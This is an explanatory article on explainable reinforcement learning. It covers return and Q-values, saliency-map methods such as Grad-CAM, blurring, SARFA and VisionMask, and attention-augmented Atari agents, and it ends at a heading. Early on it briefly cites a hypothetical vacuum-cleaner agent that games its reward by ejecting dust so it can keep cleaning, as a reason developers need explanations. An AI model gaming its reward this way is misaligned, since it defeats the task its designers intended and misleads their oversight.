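# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by what they attend to and what they expect to happen

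## What is there to explain about a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or agent, observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and repeats the process. Researchers have used this method to train systems that play Go and video games, control robots and steer vehicles. An agent can become very good at its task even though nobody, including its developers, can say why it made a particular move. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply the reasons. One kind of explanation marks the parts of the input that the agent relies on. Another predicts which rewards, events or situations the agent's action should lead to.

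*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes several reasons people want explanations of an agent's decisions. Before releasing an agent, a developer wants to know whether it relies on a coincidence in its training or has found a way to collect reward without doing its job. The paper's example of the latter is a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. Gajcin and Dusparic also expect medical experts to be reluctant to work with a treatment-planning system they cannot understand.

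### The agent loop and its numbers

Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, reduces the interaction between an agent and its environment to three signals. The environment is everything outside the agent. At time step $t$, the agent receives a state $S_t$ from the environment and responds with an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

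The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, and distant rewards count more as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Two quantities express how much return to expect. The state value is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy from there on. The Q-value is the expected return if the agent first takes some particular action $a$, whether or not the policy favours it, and follows the policy afterwards:

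$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, S_t = s\right]$$

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for an average over the actions the policy might choose and the random outcomes that might follow. The value of a state is therefore the average of its actions' Q-values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. An agent has to estimate these quantities from experience, and "the agent's Q-value" usually means the estimate.

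Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone in a grid that can fly up or down. Its first step earns nothing either way. On the lower path, it then collects a coin worth 1 point on each of the next four steps. On the upper path, it earns nothing for three more steps and then reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the Q-value of going down is $0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52$, and the Q-value of going up is $4 \times 0.95^4 = 3.26$. The starting state therefore has a value of 3.52 under a policy that always takes the action with the larger Q-value, and 3.39 under a policy that picks either direction with equal probability.

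Both paths give 4 points in total, but one gives them steadily almost from the start and the other gives them all at the end. Nobody can recover that difference from the sums 3.52 and 3.26, and someone who saw only those numbers might think the paths were nearly equivalent.

A game has far too many possible screens to list their Q-values in a table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) takes the screen as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. An actor-critic agent instead learns a policy directly (the actor), along with a value estimate (the critic) that guides the policy's training. Both kinds of agent get from the screen to an action through arithmetic on a very large number of learned weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading those weights.

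### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

Many methods for explaining neural networks were developed for image classifiers. A classifier's task ends once it has given a photograph a label, such as "dog". The next photograph is unrelated to the last, and the training data include the correct label for comparison. An explanation that marks the dog's ears and muzzle answers much of what anyone would ask.

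Like a supervised model, an agent maps an input to an output, but Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this resemblance is misleading. An agent makes a sequence of choices, each choice changes the states that come next, and the reason for a choice may be a goal or plan that can't be found by inspecting the current state.

An action can pay off long after the agent takes it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of a task in which the agent must fetch a key before it can get through a door. Early in training, the agent may pick up the key, take hundreds of pointless steps and only then reach the goal. The survey treats this as a problem for learning, because a method that credits actions by their closeness in time to the reward will credit the pointless steps more than picking up the key. The delay also makes the action harder to explain.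 Marking the key in the picture would be correct, but it would leave out the door, which is the reason the agent needs the key.

There is also no list of the correct action in each state, because designers supply a reward and leave the agent to learn how to earn it. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding the means instead, since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that the lack of correct answers makes explanations hard to test. Researchers have mostly resorted to asking whether people can predict the agent's next action, although training optimises the reward over a whole episode and the next action only as a means to it.

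Whether a move is good also depends on the reward. In the same 2025 study, researchers trained four agents on one video game, each with a different reward. One agent lost half a point for every time step it stayed alive, so running into an enemy was the correct move for it.

### One move in Ms. Pac-Man

The game was Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari maze game that appears often in this literature. The player steers Ms. Pac-Man through corridors lined with pellets, scores by eating them, and loses a life when she touches a ghost. When she eats an energy pill, the ghosts turn blue for a while and she can eat them.

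One thing to explain about a reinforcement learning agent is which parts of its input mattered to a decision. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) made two attention maps of a Ms. Pac-Man screen at which an agent of the DQN family chose to go right. The first map shades individual pixels, and the result is too blurry to tell easily which objects the agent relied on. The second shades whole objects according to how much the Q-value of the chosen move changes when each object is removed from the screen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reprints both maps and interprets the second as showing that the agent relied on Ms. Pac-Man herself and the pills along the right-hand path, but not on the icon that shows a remaining life.

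We can also ask what the same move is expected to lead to. Iyer and colleagues did not compute this for their screen, but Towers and colleagues (2024) did for a junction that is nearly its mirror image, where moving left leads towards pellets and moving right leads away from them. They modified a DQN agent to output the expected reward for each of the next 40 time steps separately, then compared the forecasts for the two moves. After a move left, the agent predicts rewards in the near future with high confidence. After a move right, the expected reward reaches only about 0.5, which means an even chance of a reward because training caps each reward at 1. The two forecasts slowly converge further ahead, so the choice mainly affects rewards in the short term.

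Knowing what an agent attends to is not enough to know what it expects, or the reverse. In Ms. Pac-Man, an attention map that marks the pellets on the right doesn't show whether the agent expects to eat them next or is using them as a landmark on the way to a blue ghost. Similarly, a forecast of steady rewards doesn't show whether the network based it on the pellets or on something else, such as Ms. Pac-Man's position in the maze. If the network used her position instead of the pellets, its forecast would stay the same after the pellets were gone, and would be wrong.

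The boundary between explaining what an agent attends to and explaining what it expects is not entirely sharp. The object maps of Iyer and colleagues mark an object as good if the Q-value falls when the object disappears, and as bad if the Q-value rises. A signed map therefore contains a little information about the future, because it separates objects associated with expected gain from those associated with expected loss. It doesn't show when the gain would come or what it would consist of.

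Researchers have put more work into explaining what an agent attends to than what it expects to happen. In a survey of more than 250 papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 54 works that explain an action by "feature importance", 31 that explain it by "expected outcomes", and four more that use both. A 2020 study by Anderson and colleagues appears in both of the longer lists, so the overlap is actually five.

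These categories cover somewhat more than the Ms. Pac-Man example shows. Of the 54 works on feature importance, 32 produce attention maps. Another 15 score each entry of a state with SHAP or LIME, general-purpose tools that estimate how much each input contributes to an output. Five construct an altered state in which the agent would have acted differently. Among the works on expected outcomes, 16 predict future states or features of them, and 10 deal with rewards, mostly by splitting the reward into named parts (reward decomposition).

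Saulières suspects that few papers explain whole sequences of actions because the field has followed the example of classifier explanations. The same influence probably explains why feature importance is the most common kind of explanation. Attention maps carry over from classifiers to agents almost unchanged, but there was no classifier method to adapt for explaining what an agent expects to happen, because a classifier's label has no consequences within its task.

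### One decision or a habit, added afterwards or built in

The attention map and the reward forecast both concern one decision in one state. Researchers call such explanations local, and call explanations of the agent's overall behaviour global. A global explanation may be a decision tree that imitates the policy, or a policy summary, which is a short selection of clips showing how the agent generally plays. Saulières counts 176 works on the policy as a whole, 90 on a single action and only 13 on a sequence of actions.

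Explaining a single decision cannot answer some questions about an agent. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical music recommender that performs well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of queries. Each of those choices is unobjectionable on its own. The problem is how often the recommender makes them, which even an accurate explanation of one recommendation cannot address. Conversely, clips of typical play do not explain why Ms. Pac-Man turned right at one junction. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) therefore combines the two kinds of explanation for Pac-Man agents, using clips to show the general strategy and decomposed rewards to explain individual decisions.

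Explanations also differ in when they are produced. Gajcin and Dusparic call a model intrinsically explainable if a person can read its structure directly, as with a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and treats the model as a black box. Saliency maps are post-hoc, since they are computed from a finished agent. Built-in attention, used in 15 of the 32 attention-map works in the survey, is a part of the network that weights regions of the input before the agent chooses an action. It is only partly intrinsic, because it does not make an agent readable in the way a decision tree is. A person can see the weights on the image, but the layers that turn the weighted image into an action remain opaque.

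Consequence predictions can fall between the camps. To produce their 40-step forecasts, Towers and colleagues used trained Atari agents to teach new agents with a modified output. The new agents scored about as well as their teachers, but the forecasts explain the new agents. Using them to explain the original agents requires assuming that the two decide alike.

### Faithful to the agent, useful to a person

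That assumption concerns faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what produced the agent's decision. Usefulness is a separate property, and depends on whether the explanation helps a person understand the agent or do some task better. In the 2025 study, Towers and colleagues adopt a definition of explainability that requires both an accurate description of the model's inner workings and a form that users can understand.

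An explanation can easily be faithful to the agent's computation without making sense to people, or the reverse. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful but useless. Saulières describes work by Ehsan and colleagues, who collected people's explanations for pairs of states and actions and trained a model on them. That model may well produce sentences that people find sensible, but its training doesn't tie them to the computation inside the agent. Attention maps can raise the same doubt. A viewer who sees a bright patch over a ghost will readily assume the agent is trying to avoid the ghost, whether or not its choice depended on the ghost in that way.

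Faithfulness and usefulness call for different experiments. To test faithfulness, a researcher can change the input or the network and check whether the explanation and the agent's behaviour change together, which requires no human participants. To test usefulness, the researcher needs people to do a task whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Asking them whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute. In the 2025 study by Towers and colleagues, participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, only 55 included a user study of any sort.

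## How can we compute which regions of the input an agent relies on?

A saliency map is a heat map of how strongly the agent's output depends on each region of an input frame. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a very small change in each pixel. Perturbation methods alter part of the frame, run the agent on the altered frame and compare the output with the original. Saulières counts ten works that apply perturbation to agents and seven that apply gradients. A more recent approach trains a second network to produce the map.

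### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest map is the derivative of the chosen action's Q-value with respect to each pixel. A pixel scores highly if changing its brightness slightly would change the Q-value a lot. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives every pixel's score at once. Iyer and colleagues made their blurry pixel map of Ms. Pac-Man this way.

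*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) gives one reason such derivative-based maps are hard to read. The change to the input that raises an output fastest is usually a pattern of tiny adjustments that doesn't look like a real game screen. The derivative therefore describes how the agent responds to images it will never receive, whereas a person wants to know what would happen if the ball were somewhere else or missing.

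Grad-CAM, a method from image classification, avoids the problem partly by working further inside the network. An agent that plays from pixels usually begins with convolutional layers, which turn the image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map responds to some visual pattern and keeps track of roughly where the pattern occurs. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied Grad-CAM to actor-critic agents. Let $h^a$ be the network's raw score for action $a$ and $L^k$ the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer. Averaging the derivative over all $Z$ positions in the grid gives the weight of that feature map for the action:

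$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial h^a}{\partial L^k_{ij}}$$

The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values in the sum to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the screen. The map is specific to one action and can be computed without altering any frames, but it can't be finer than the grid of the last convolutional layer.

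Weitkamp and colleagues used these maps to look for gaps in what their agents had learned. Their agent for Seaquest, a submarine game, never learned to surface for air, and the map did not strongly highlight the oxygen bar in the frames before it died. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the map mainly highlighted the icons for the remaining torpedoes, even when the agent chose an action that could not fire one. Both agents fired all their torpedoes at the start of each level, although torpedoes are most useful against the boss at the end. The maps fit the behaviour in both games, but the researchers picked the frames by hand and interpreted them by eye.

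### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues developed the perturbation method that most later work on agents starts from. It measures how much the agent's output changes when the information in one small part of the screen becomes less certain.

Greydanus and colleagues remove information from a patch of the input by blurring it. If the patch contains the ball in Pong, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels and makes its position vague. The more obvious method, covering the patch with a grey square, also adds information because the square has its own colour and sharp edges. A grey square could, for example, make a classifier more likely to predict an elephant.

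Let $I_t$ be the current frame and $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of the whole frame. The mask $M(i,j)$ is close to 1 at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades towards 0 around it along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame uses the blurred copy where the mask is high and the original everywhere else:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The next step is to run the agent on the altered frame. Its actor produces one unbounded number per action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the logits, summed over all actions:

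$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, $I_{1:t}$ for the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same sequence with the last frame altered. A second map uses the critic's estimate of the state value in place of the logits:

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2$$

The actor's map shows which regions affect the choice of action, and the critic's map shows which regions affect how much return the agent expects. For each map, the researchers computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, using 256 altered frames, and then enlarged the result.

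### What the maps showed in Pong and Breakout

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up the shot, the map marked almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. After the shot, the map centred on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had memorised a precise series of moves that works because this opponent always behaves in the same way. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. Using Grad-CAM, Weitkamp and colleagues similarly found that their fully trained Pong agent repeated one winning shot and mostly did not react to the ball, while an agent at an early stage of training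 tracked it.

The agent's memory complicates the Pong result. It carries information from earlier frames, but the method blurs only the latest one. The ball's path is already in the memory, so blurring the ball once may change little even if the agent depends heavily on the ball. A low score means that the agent doesn't need the region in this frame, not that it ignores the object. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory separately by shrinking the memory vector by 1%. The effect on the policy was largest just before the ball met the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

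The critic's behavior was clearer in Breakout. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall and score many points. The critic's map was nearly blank at first, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected the site of the tunnel to stand out from early in the game. Twenty frames later, the map marked the far left of the wall and kept doing so for the next 70 frames.

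The maps also helped to explain failures. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents did not avoid ghosts, and their maps marked the corridors but not the ghosts or Ms. Pac-Man herself. Corridors change appearance as she eats the dots, so the agents may have been using them to track her position. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that agents received zero for being caught, so they had no direct penalty to learn from.

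### A deliberately overfitted agent

These readings have no known right answer to check them against, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose main source of information they could control. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and used the pixels' brightness to encode the action a strong expert agent would take. One group learned to imitate the expert with these hints. A control group trained the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. They could tell them apart by their saliency maps in all three games tested, because the maps of the agents that had overfitted to the real hints highlighted the hint pixels.

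The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one overfitted and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who said the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 11 without the maps to 18 with them, while the number who chose the overfitted agent fell from 15 to 8. Five students could not tell either time. With the maps, 21 students said that the overfitted agent mainly used the hint pixels.

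This is good evidence that the method can find a strong, compact cue planted at a fixed place. It's weaker evidence about ordinary agents, which may combine information from several moving objects. The user test also had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing. Even with the explanations, 13 of the 31 students failed to pick the control agent, although the cue was very obvious.

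### Separating the chosen action from the others

The squared change adds up the effects on all actions, but a person usually wants to know why the agent chose one of them. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to a square where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position far worse whatever White plays. The value and all the Q-values therefore drop, and the older methods mark the queen as important. The older policy map also marks a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move more attractive, although the value of the move Stockfish played stays the same.

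SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method by Puri and colleagues, scores features using one term for specificity and one for relevance. Specificity means that a feature should score highly only if altering it lowers the chosen action's value relative to the others. Relevance means that a feature should score lower if altering it changes the other actions' values relative to one another.

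Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the state with one feature altered. The first term applies softmax to the Q-values and measures how far the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

The second term leaves out the chosen action and applies softmax to the rest, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$ over the remaining actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, compares this distribution after and before the alteration:

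$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a\neq\hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

If the other actions keep their relative standing, $D_{KL}$ is 0 and $K$ is 1. The more they shift, the closer $K$ gets to 0. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is small whenever either of them is small:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

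Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values (2, 1, 0), so it chooses the first, and softmax gives that action a probability of 0.665. Altering region A changes the Q-values to (1, 1, 0), while altering region B changes them to (1, 0, −1).

When the squared-change score is computed on the Q-values, altering region A changes one of them by 1, which gives ½ × 1 = 0.5. Altering region B changes all three by 1, which gives ½ × 3 = 1.5, so the map would show B as three times as important as A. But altering B lowers every Q-value equally, so the softmax probabilities and the agent's preference for the first action stay the same, whereas altering A leaves the first action tied with the second.

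SARFA reverses the order. Altering A lowers the first action's probability to 0.422, so $\Delta p$ = 0.243. The other two actions keep their values of 1 and 0, so $D_{KL}$ = 0 and $K$ = 1. The score is 2 × 0.243 / 1.243, or about 0.39. Altering B gives $\Delta p$ = 0, so the score is 0.

The KL term has no effect in either case, but it does affect the score of a region C whose alteration changes the Q-values to (2, 1, 3). The chosen action is as good as before, but the third action has become better, as with the black pawn in the chess position. The first action's probability falls to 0.245, so $\Delta p$ = 0.421. The other two actions have swapped ranks, which gives $D_{KL}$ = 0.829 and $K$ = 0.547, and the score is 0.48.

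| Altered region | New Q-values | Half the squared change | Drop in the chosen Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| B | (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (2, 1, 3) | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

Without the KL term, C would have scored 0.59. The term lowers the score but still leaves C above A, so SARFA satisfies specificity much better than it satisfies relevance. Whether C should score low is also debatable. If a ghost blocks the better corridor, the ghost is a good reason to take the other one, even though removing the ghost would not change the value of the corridor taken.

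The softmax causes another weakness. If the chosen action leads the next best by 20 points, its probability is almost exactly 1. Even if altering a region halves this lead, the probability barely changes, so the region gets a score near 0. The same agent would produce a very different map if all its rewards were divided by 20.

A Q-value contains both the value of the state and the advantage of one action over the others. A matters to the choice of action, whereas B affects only the value of the state. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, saw the same difference in Atari games. The score display carries a lot of information about how a game is going but little about where to move next. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted it, while all the other methods they tested regularly did.

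To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues asked three chess experts to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA identified them better than the two older methods did. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning that a piece the experts marked had a 92% chance of scoring higher than one they did not. Combining the two terms also worked better than using either alone, and chess players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than without any. But agreement with experts only shows that a map makes sense to people, and a program could choose the right move for reasons that no expert would give.

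Puri and colleagues name three limits of SARFA, which also apply to the older perturbation methods. Removing things can't show that an absence matters, although an empty file often makes a chess move possible. Some alterations produce impossible states, such as Pong without a paddle. Each of these methods also alters only one feature at a time. If either of two ghosts would make Ms. Pac-Man turn back, removing one doesn't change the agent's action, so both get a score near 0.

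### Scoring whole objects

The object maps of Iyer and colleagues score ghosts and pellets instead of patches of the screen. Their program first finds the objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of each kind of object across the screen and noting where it fits. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour, and the object's score is the resulting drop in the chosen action's Q-value:

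$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s_o$ is the screen without the object. The amount of computation grows with the number of objects rather than the size of the screen, but someone has to supply the templates, and the agent may rely on something that has no template. The score also fails to distinguish region A from region B, equalling 1 for both, because it ignores what happens to the other actions.

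Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people. In one task, participants watched a clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of object maps came from it. They were right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the other task, they predicted the next move from either object maps or ordinary screenshots. The two groups did about equally well overall, at 58.0% and 56.5%, but results varied widely between situations. The maps helped where the agent's priorities differed from a human player's. In one trial, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some pellets. Of the participants with screenshots, 75% expected her to go for the cherry, while 60% of those with object maps correctly predicted that she would carry on down.

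Grouping saliency by object also lets researchers compare many maps at once. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average the totals over 50 frames. This gives a profile of the agent, such as 60% bricks and 20% ball, that researchers can follow through training. Their main maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. They repeated the main results with gradient and perturbation maps.

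Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms: DQN, its close relative QR-DQN, and the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. Early in training, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle. Later, about 60% of the DQN and QR-DQN agents' attention returned to the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks did not affect any of the agents. QR-DQN had reached about the same final score as the actor-critic agents, so the scores could not have revealed this weakness.

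This is a better way to use saliency maps than interpreting a few chosen frames, because the researchers used the profile to make a prediction that could have turned out wrong, then checked it by changing the game.

### Training a network to draw the map

The blur method, object maps and SARFA date from 2017 to 2019, and researchers still compare newer methods with them. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents VisionMask as a remedy for some weaknesses these older methods share. A perturbation method applies a fixed rule such as a blur, starts from scratch at each frame, and measures the effect of each region separately. The agent often chooses a different action when it sees only the regions the method marks, with the rest blanked out. VisionMask trains a network to find regions that together are enough for the agent to make the same decision.

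The network is DeepLabv3, a design for image segmentation, the task of deciding which object each pixel belongs to. It takes the agent's screen and outputs one mask for every available action, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. A value near 1 means that the pixel supports that action. For each mask $m_i$, the method makes two composite images from the screen $s$ and a plain background $r$:

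$$s_i = s\odot m_i + r\odot(1-m_i), \qquad \tilde s_i = s\odot(1-m_i) + r\odot m_i$$

One version of the input keeps what the mask marks, and the other keeps everything else. Both go through the agent, and its responses show how good the mask is, so nobody has to label any images. Training adjusts only the mask network and leaves the agent's weights frozen.

Three penalties guide the training. The most important one contrasts the chosen action $a$ with its alternatives. Write $z_{ij}$ for the agent's logit for action $j$ when it receives the image made with mask $i$. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is

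$$L_{\text{action}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ai}}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

The first part is small if the chosen action's mask makes the agent prefer that action to all others. The second part is small if the chosen action gets a higher logit with its own mask than with any other action's mask. If Ms. Pac-Man goes right, the mask for "right" should make the agent go right, and the mask for "left" should not.

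Another penalty discourages the agent from favoring some actions over others when it sees only the leftover image $\tilde s_i$. If the mask has caught everything that matters, the agent should have no basis for choosing and give all actions about equal probability. The last penalty keeps the masks small, since a mask that covered the whole screen would minimize the other two.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask in six environments with the blur method, SARFA, LIME, RISE (which averages the results of many random masks) and Explainer (an earlier mask-drawing network for image classifiers). One measure was accuracy, the percentage of frames in which the agent chooses its original action when it receives only the masked image.

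| Environment | Blur | SARFA | Explainer | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 16.9 | 16.9 | 92.2 | 95.9 |
| Enduro | 27.4 | 27.9 | 90.2 | 98.7 |
| Seaquest | 44.6 | 44.8 | 95.3 | 99.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1 | 42.4 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| VizDoom | 75.2 | 76.1 | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| Highway driving | 92.7 | 97.6 | 95.0 | 98.1 |

VisionMask has far higher accuracy than the older perturbation methods in the first four games, but this measure favours it. Accuracy is how often the masked image leads the agent to its original action, and VisionMask is trained to produce masked images that do this. The blur method and SARFA were designed to rank regions, not to produce maps that could be used as masks.

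Two other measures use only the ranking. Deletion removes pixels starting with the most important and records how quickly the probability of the chosen action falls, so lower scores are better. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, so higher scores are better. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA came close to VisionMask on deletion, at 18.8 against 17.0, but was far behind on insertion, at 15.6 against 62.8. SARFA had found pixels that the agent needed for its decision, but they weren't enough to produce it, as one would expect from a method that tests features one at a time. Insertion is also where VisionMask improves most clearly on its predecessors.

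VisionMask had the best accuracy, insertion and deletion scores in every environment, except in Super Mario Bros., where RISE had a better deletion score. Its maps were not the most stable under small changes to the screen, and they were usually not the most concentrated. In VizDoom, a 3D shooting game, they were less concentrated than those of every other method except RISE.

It is less certain how much of the gain comes from contrasting actions, because Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask without several of its other parts but not without that one. The best evidence is the comparison with Explainer, which also learns its masks but groups all the alternative actions together. In Super Mario Bros., Explainer scored 49.0 on insertion and VisionMask scored 67.6. With Explainer's penalty on mask size, VisionMask still scored 64.3, so the penalty can't account for most of the difference.

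Researchers can also check a mask by changing what it marks and seeing whether the agent acts differently. In one Super Mario Bros. frame, the agent moved left and the mask marked a Piranha Plant. When Zuo and colleagues removed the plant, the agent jumped right. In Seaquest, the agent fired while a shark was following it and stopped when they removed the shark. They also showed 63 people nine decisions with masks, and over 89% found the masks helpful for understanding the decisions. The participants saw no other kind of map and had no task to perform, so this is weak evidence of how much they understood.

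VisionMask requires training a separate mask network for each agent, with gradients passed through that agent. SARFA needs only the Q-values, so it can explain a program like Stockfish, which gradients can't pass through. Once trained, a VisionMask network produces its masks in a single pass, while the blur method needs hundreds of altered frames. But each mask is a prediction by one neural network about another, and it may be wrong on screens unlike those in the mask network's training data. Running the agent on the masked image takes little computation and can catch some of these errors.

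## Can an agent be built to show where it looks?

An agent with built-in attention gives each region of the screen a weight that controls how much information from that region reaches the policy. Researchers can see the attention map just by displaying these weights.

### Soft attention, step by step

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an Atari agent that later researchers often use for comparison. Convolutional layers and a recurrent layer, which carries information over from earlier frames, turn each screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Every cell has a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers. The key determines how well the cell matches a search, and the value is the information the cell can pass on. Another part of the network produces a query, a list of the same length as a key. The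 score of cell $(i,j)$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the query $q$ and the key $K$:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \sum_l q_l K_{ijl}$$

A softmax over all positions turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The answer to the query is the sum of the values $V$, each multiplied by its cell's weight:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\tilde A_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{\tilde A_{i'j'}}}, \qquad a_c = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}V_{ijc}$$

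Suppose there are only three cells, containing a ghost, a pellet and a wall, with scores of 4, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the answer is almost entirely the ghost's value. This kind of attention is "soft" because every cell keeps a weight above zero, which lets ordinary gradient training adjust the weights.

The agent makes four queries at each time step, and information from the current screen reaches the policy only through the four answers. The grid's values contain 64,800 numbers, while the answers contain 736, so the agent has to be selective. If it gave every cell equal weight, each answer would be an average of the whole screen, and the details would blur together. The attention maps are the four sets of weights, enlarged and laid over the screen.

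### "What" and "where"

The order of the parts doesn't affect a sum, so an answer would be the same if two cells swapped places. Mott and colleagues therefore attach 64 fixed numbers to every key and value to encode the cell's position. One part of a query matches content and another matches position. A query can find a ghost anywhere on the screen and return its position, or select a position and return whatever is there. Comparing how much each part adds to a cell's score shows which kind of search produced a bright region.

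In the racing game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon for cars and then tracked them by content. Another mostly used position to attend to the stretch of road just ahead of the player's car.

The queries come from the agent's memory from the previous time step, not from the current screen. To test whether this matters, Mott and colleagues trained two other agents on seven games. One used the same queries at every step, and the other had no queries and weighted each cell by the size of its key. The original agent scored much higher than both in five games, and all three tied in Enduro. But in Seaquest, the agent with fixed queries reached 1,436% of the human score, while the original reached only 28%. Mott and colleagues suggest that Seaquest's enemies appear in such a regular pattern that the agent has little need to adjust its search.

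### Strategies in the maps

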